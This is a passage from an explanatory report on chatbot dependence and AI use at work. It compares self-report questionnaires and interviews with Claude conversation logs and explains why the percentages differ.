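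The existing questionnaires mostly draw on clinical ideas of addiction or on emotional attachment. The study took items from several of them, including the two that Fang and colleagues used in the OpenAI and MIT trial to measure emotional dependence and problematic use. That trial may therefore have missed the kind of dependence that young adults recognise in themselves.

None of this is evidence of clinical addiction. The study cites a warning by Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues that applying the criteria for substance addiction to chatbots risks treating ordinary behaviour as an illness. Someone can feel dependent on a chatbot as people do on a car, without craving it or being unable to stop. The 625 people in the deactivation experiment had all agreed to give up assistants for $40 a week, and of those in the 14-day group who finished, 81% complied fully. This shows that many regular users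 can stop when paid to, but not that compulsion is rare, because people with a compulsion would presumably have been less likely to sign up.

Self-reports can't confirm the loss of skill either. A person who feels worse at writing may be right, or may be comparing their own drafts with a chatbot's. To find out, researchers would need to test people's unaided work before and after a period of use, and compare the results with those of a similar group that didn't use an assistant.

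### Where self-report and logs disagree

Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals about their work and compared their answers with Claude conversations. In the interviews, 65% said AI's main role was working with them, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In the conversations, Claude worked with the user in 47% of cases and did the task for them in 49%, with the rest unclassified.

People may overstate how much of the work they do themselves. They have some reason to, since 69% of the general sample mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas."

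But the interview percentage counts people, while the log percentage counts conversations. If every professional worked with Claude in 55% of conversations and handed over the task in the other 45%, all of them could accurately say that its main role was collaborative. The interviews would then show 100% and the logs 55%. Anthropic also points out that the interviewees may not resemble Claude's users, and that people may rework Claude's output after the conversation ends, which would make their use more collaborative than it looks in the logs.

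Interviews and conversation records also appear to disagree about unreliable answers. These were the most common worry in the 81,000 interviews, but *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* identified invented information as the main source of friction in only about 4% of Claude conversations. Someone who has 20 conversations, each with a 4% chance of this problem, has a 56% chance of encountering it at least once. Most users can therefore experience a problem that occurs in few conversations, and a single invented citation in an important document can make someone wary.

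When self-reports and logs measure the same behaviour over the same period, the logs are usually more reliable. The participants in the deactivation experiment who thought they had cut down on ChatGPT are an example.
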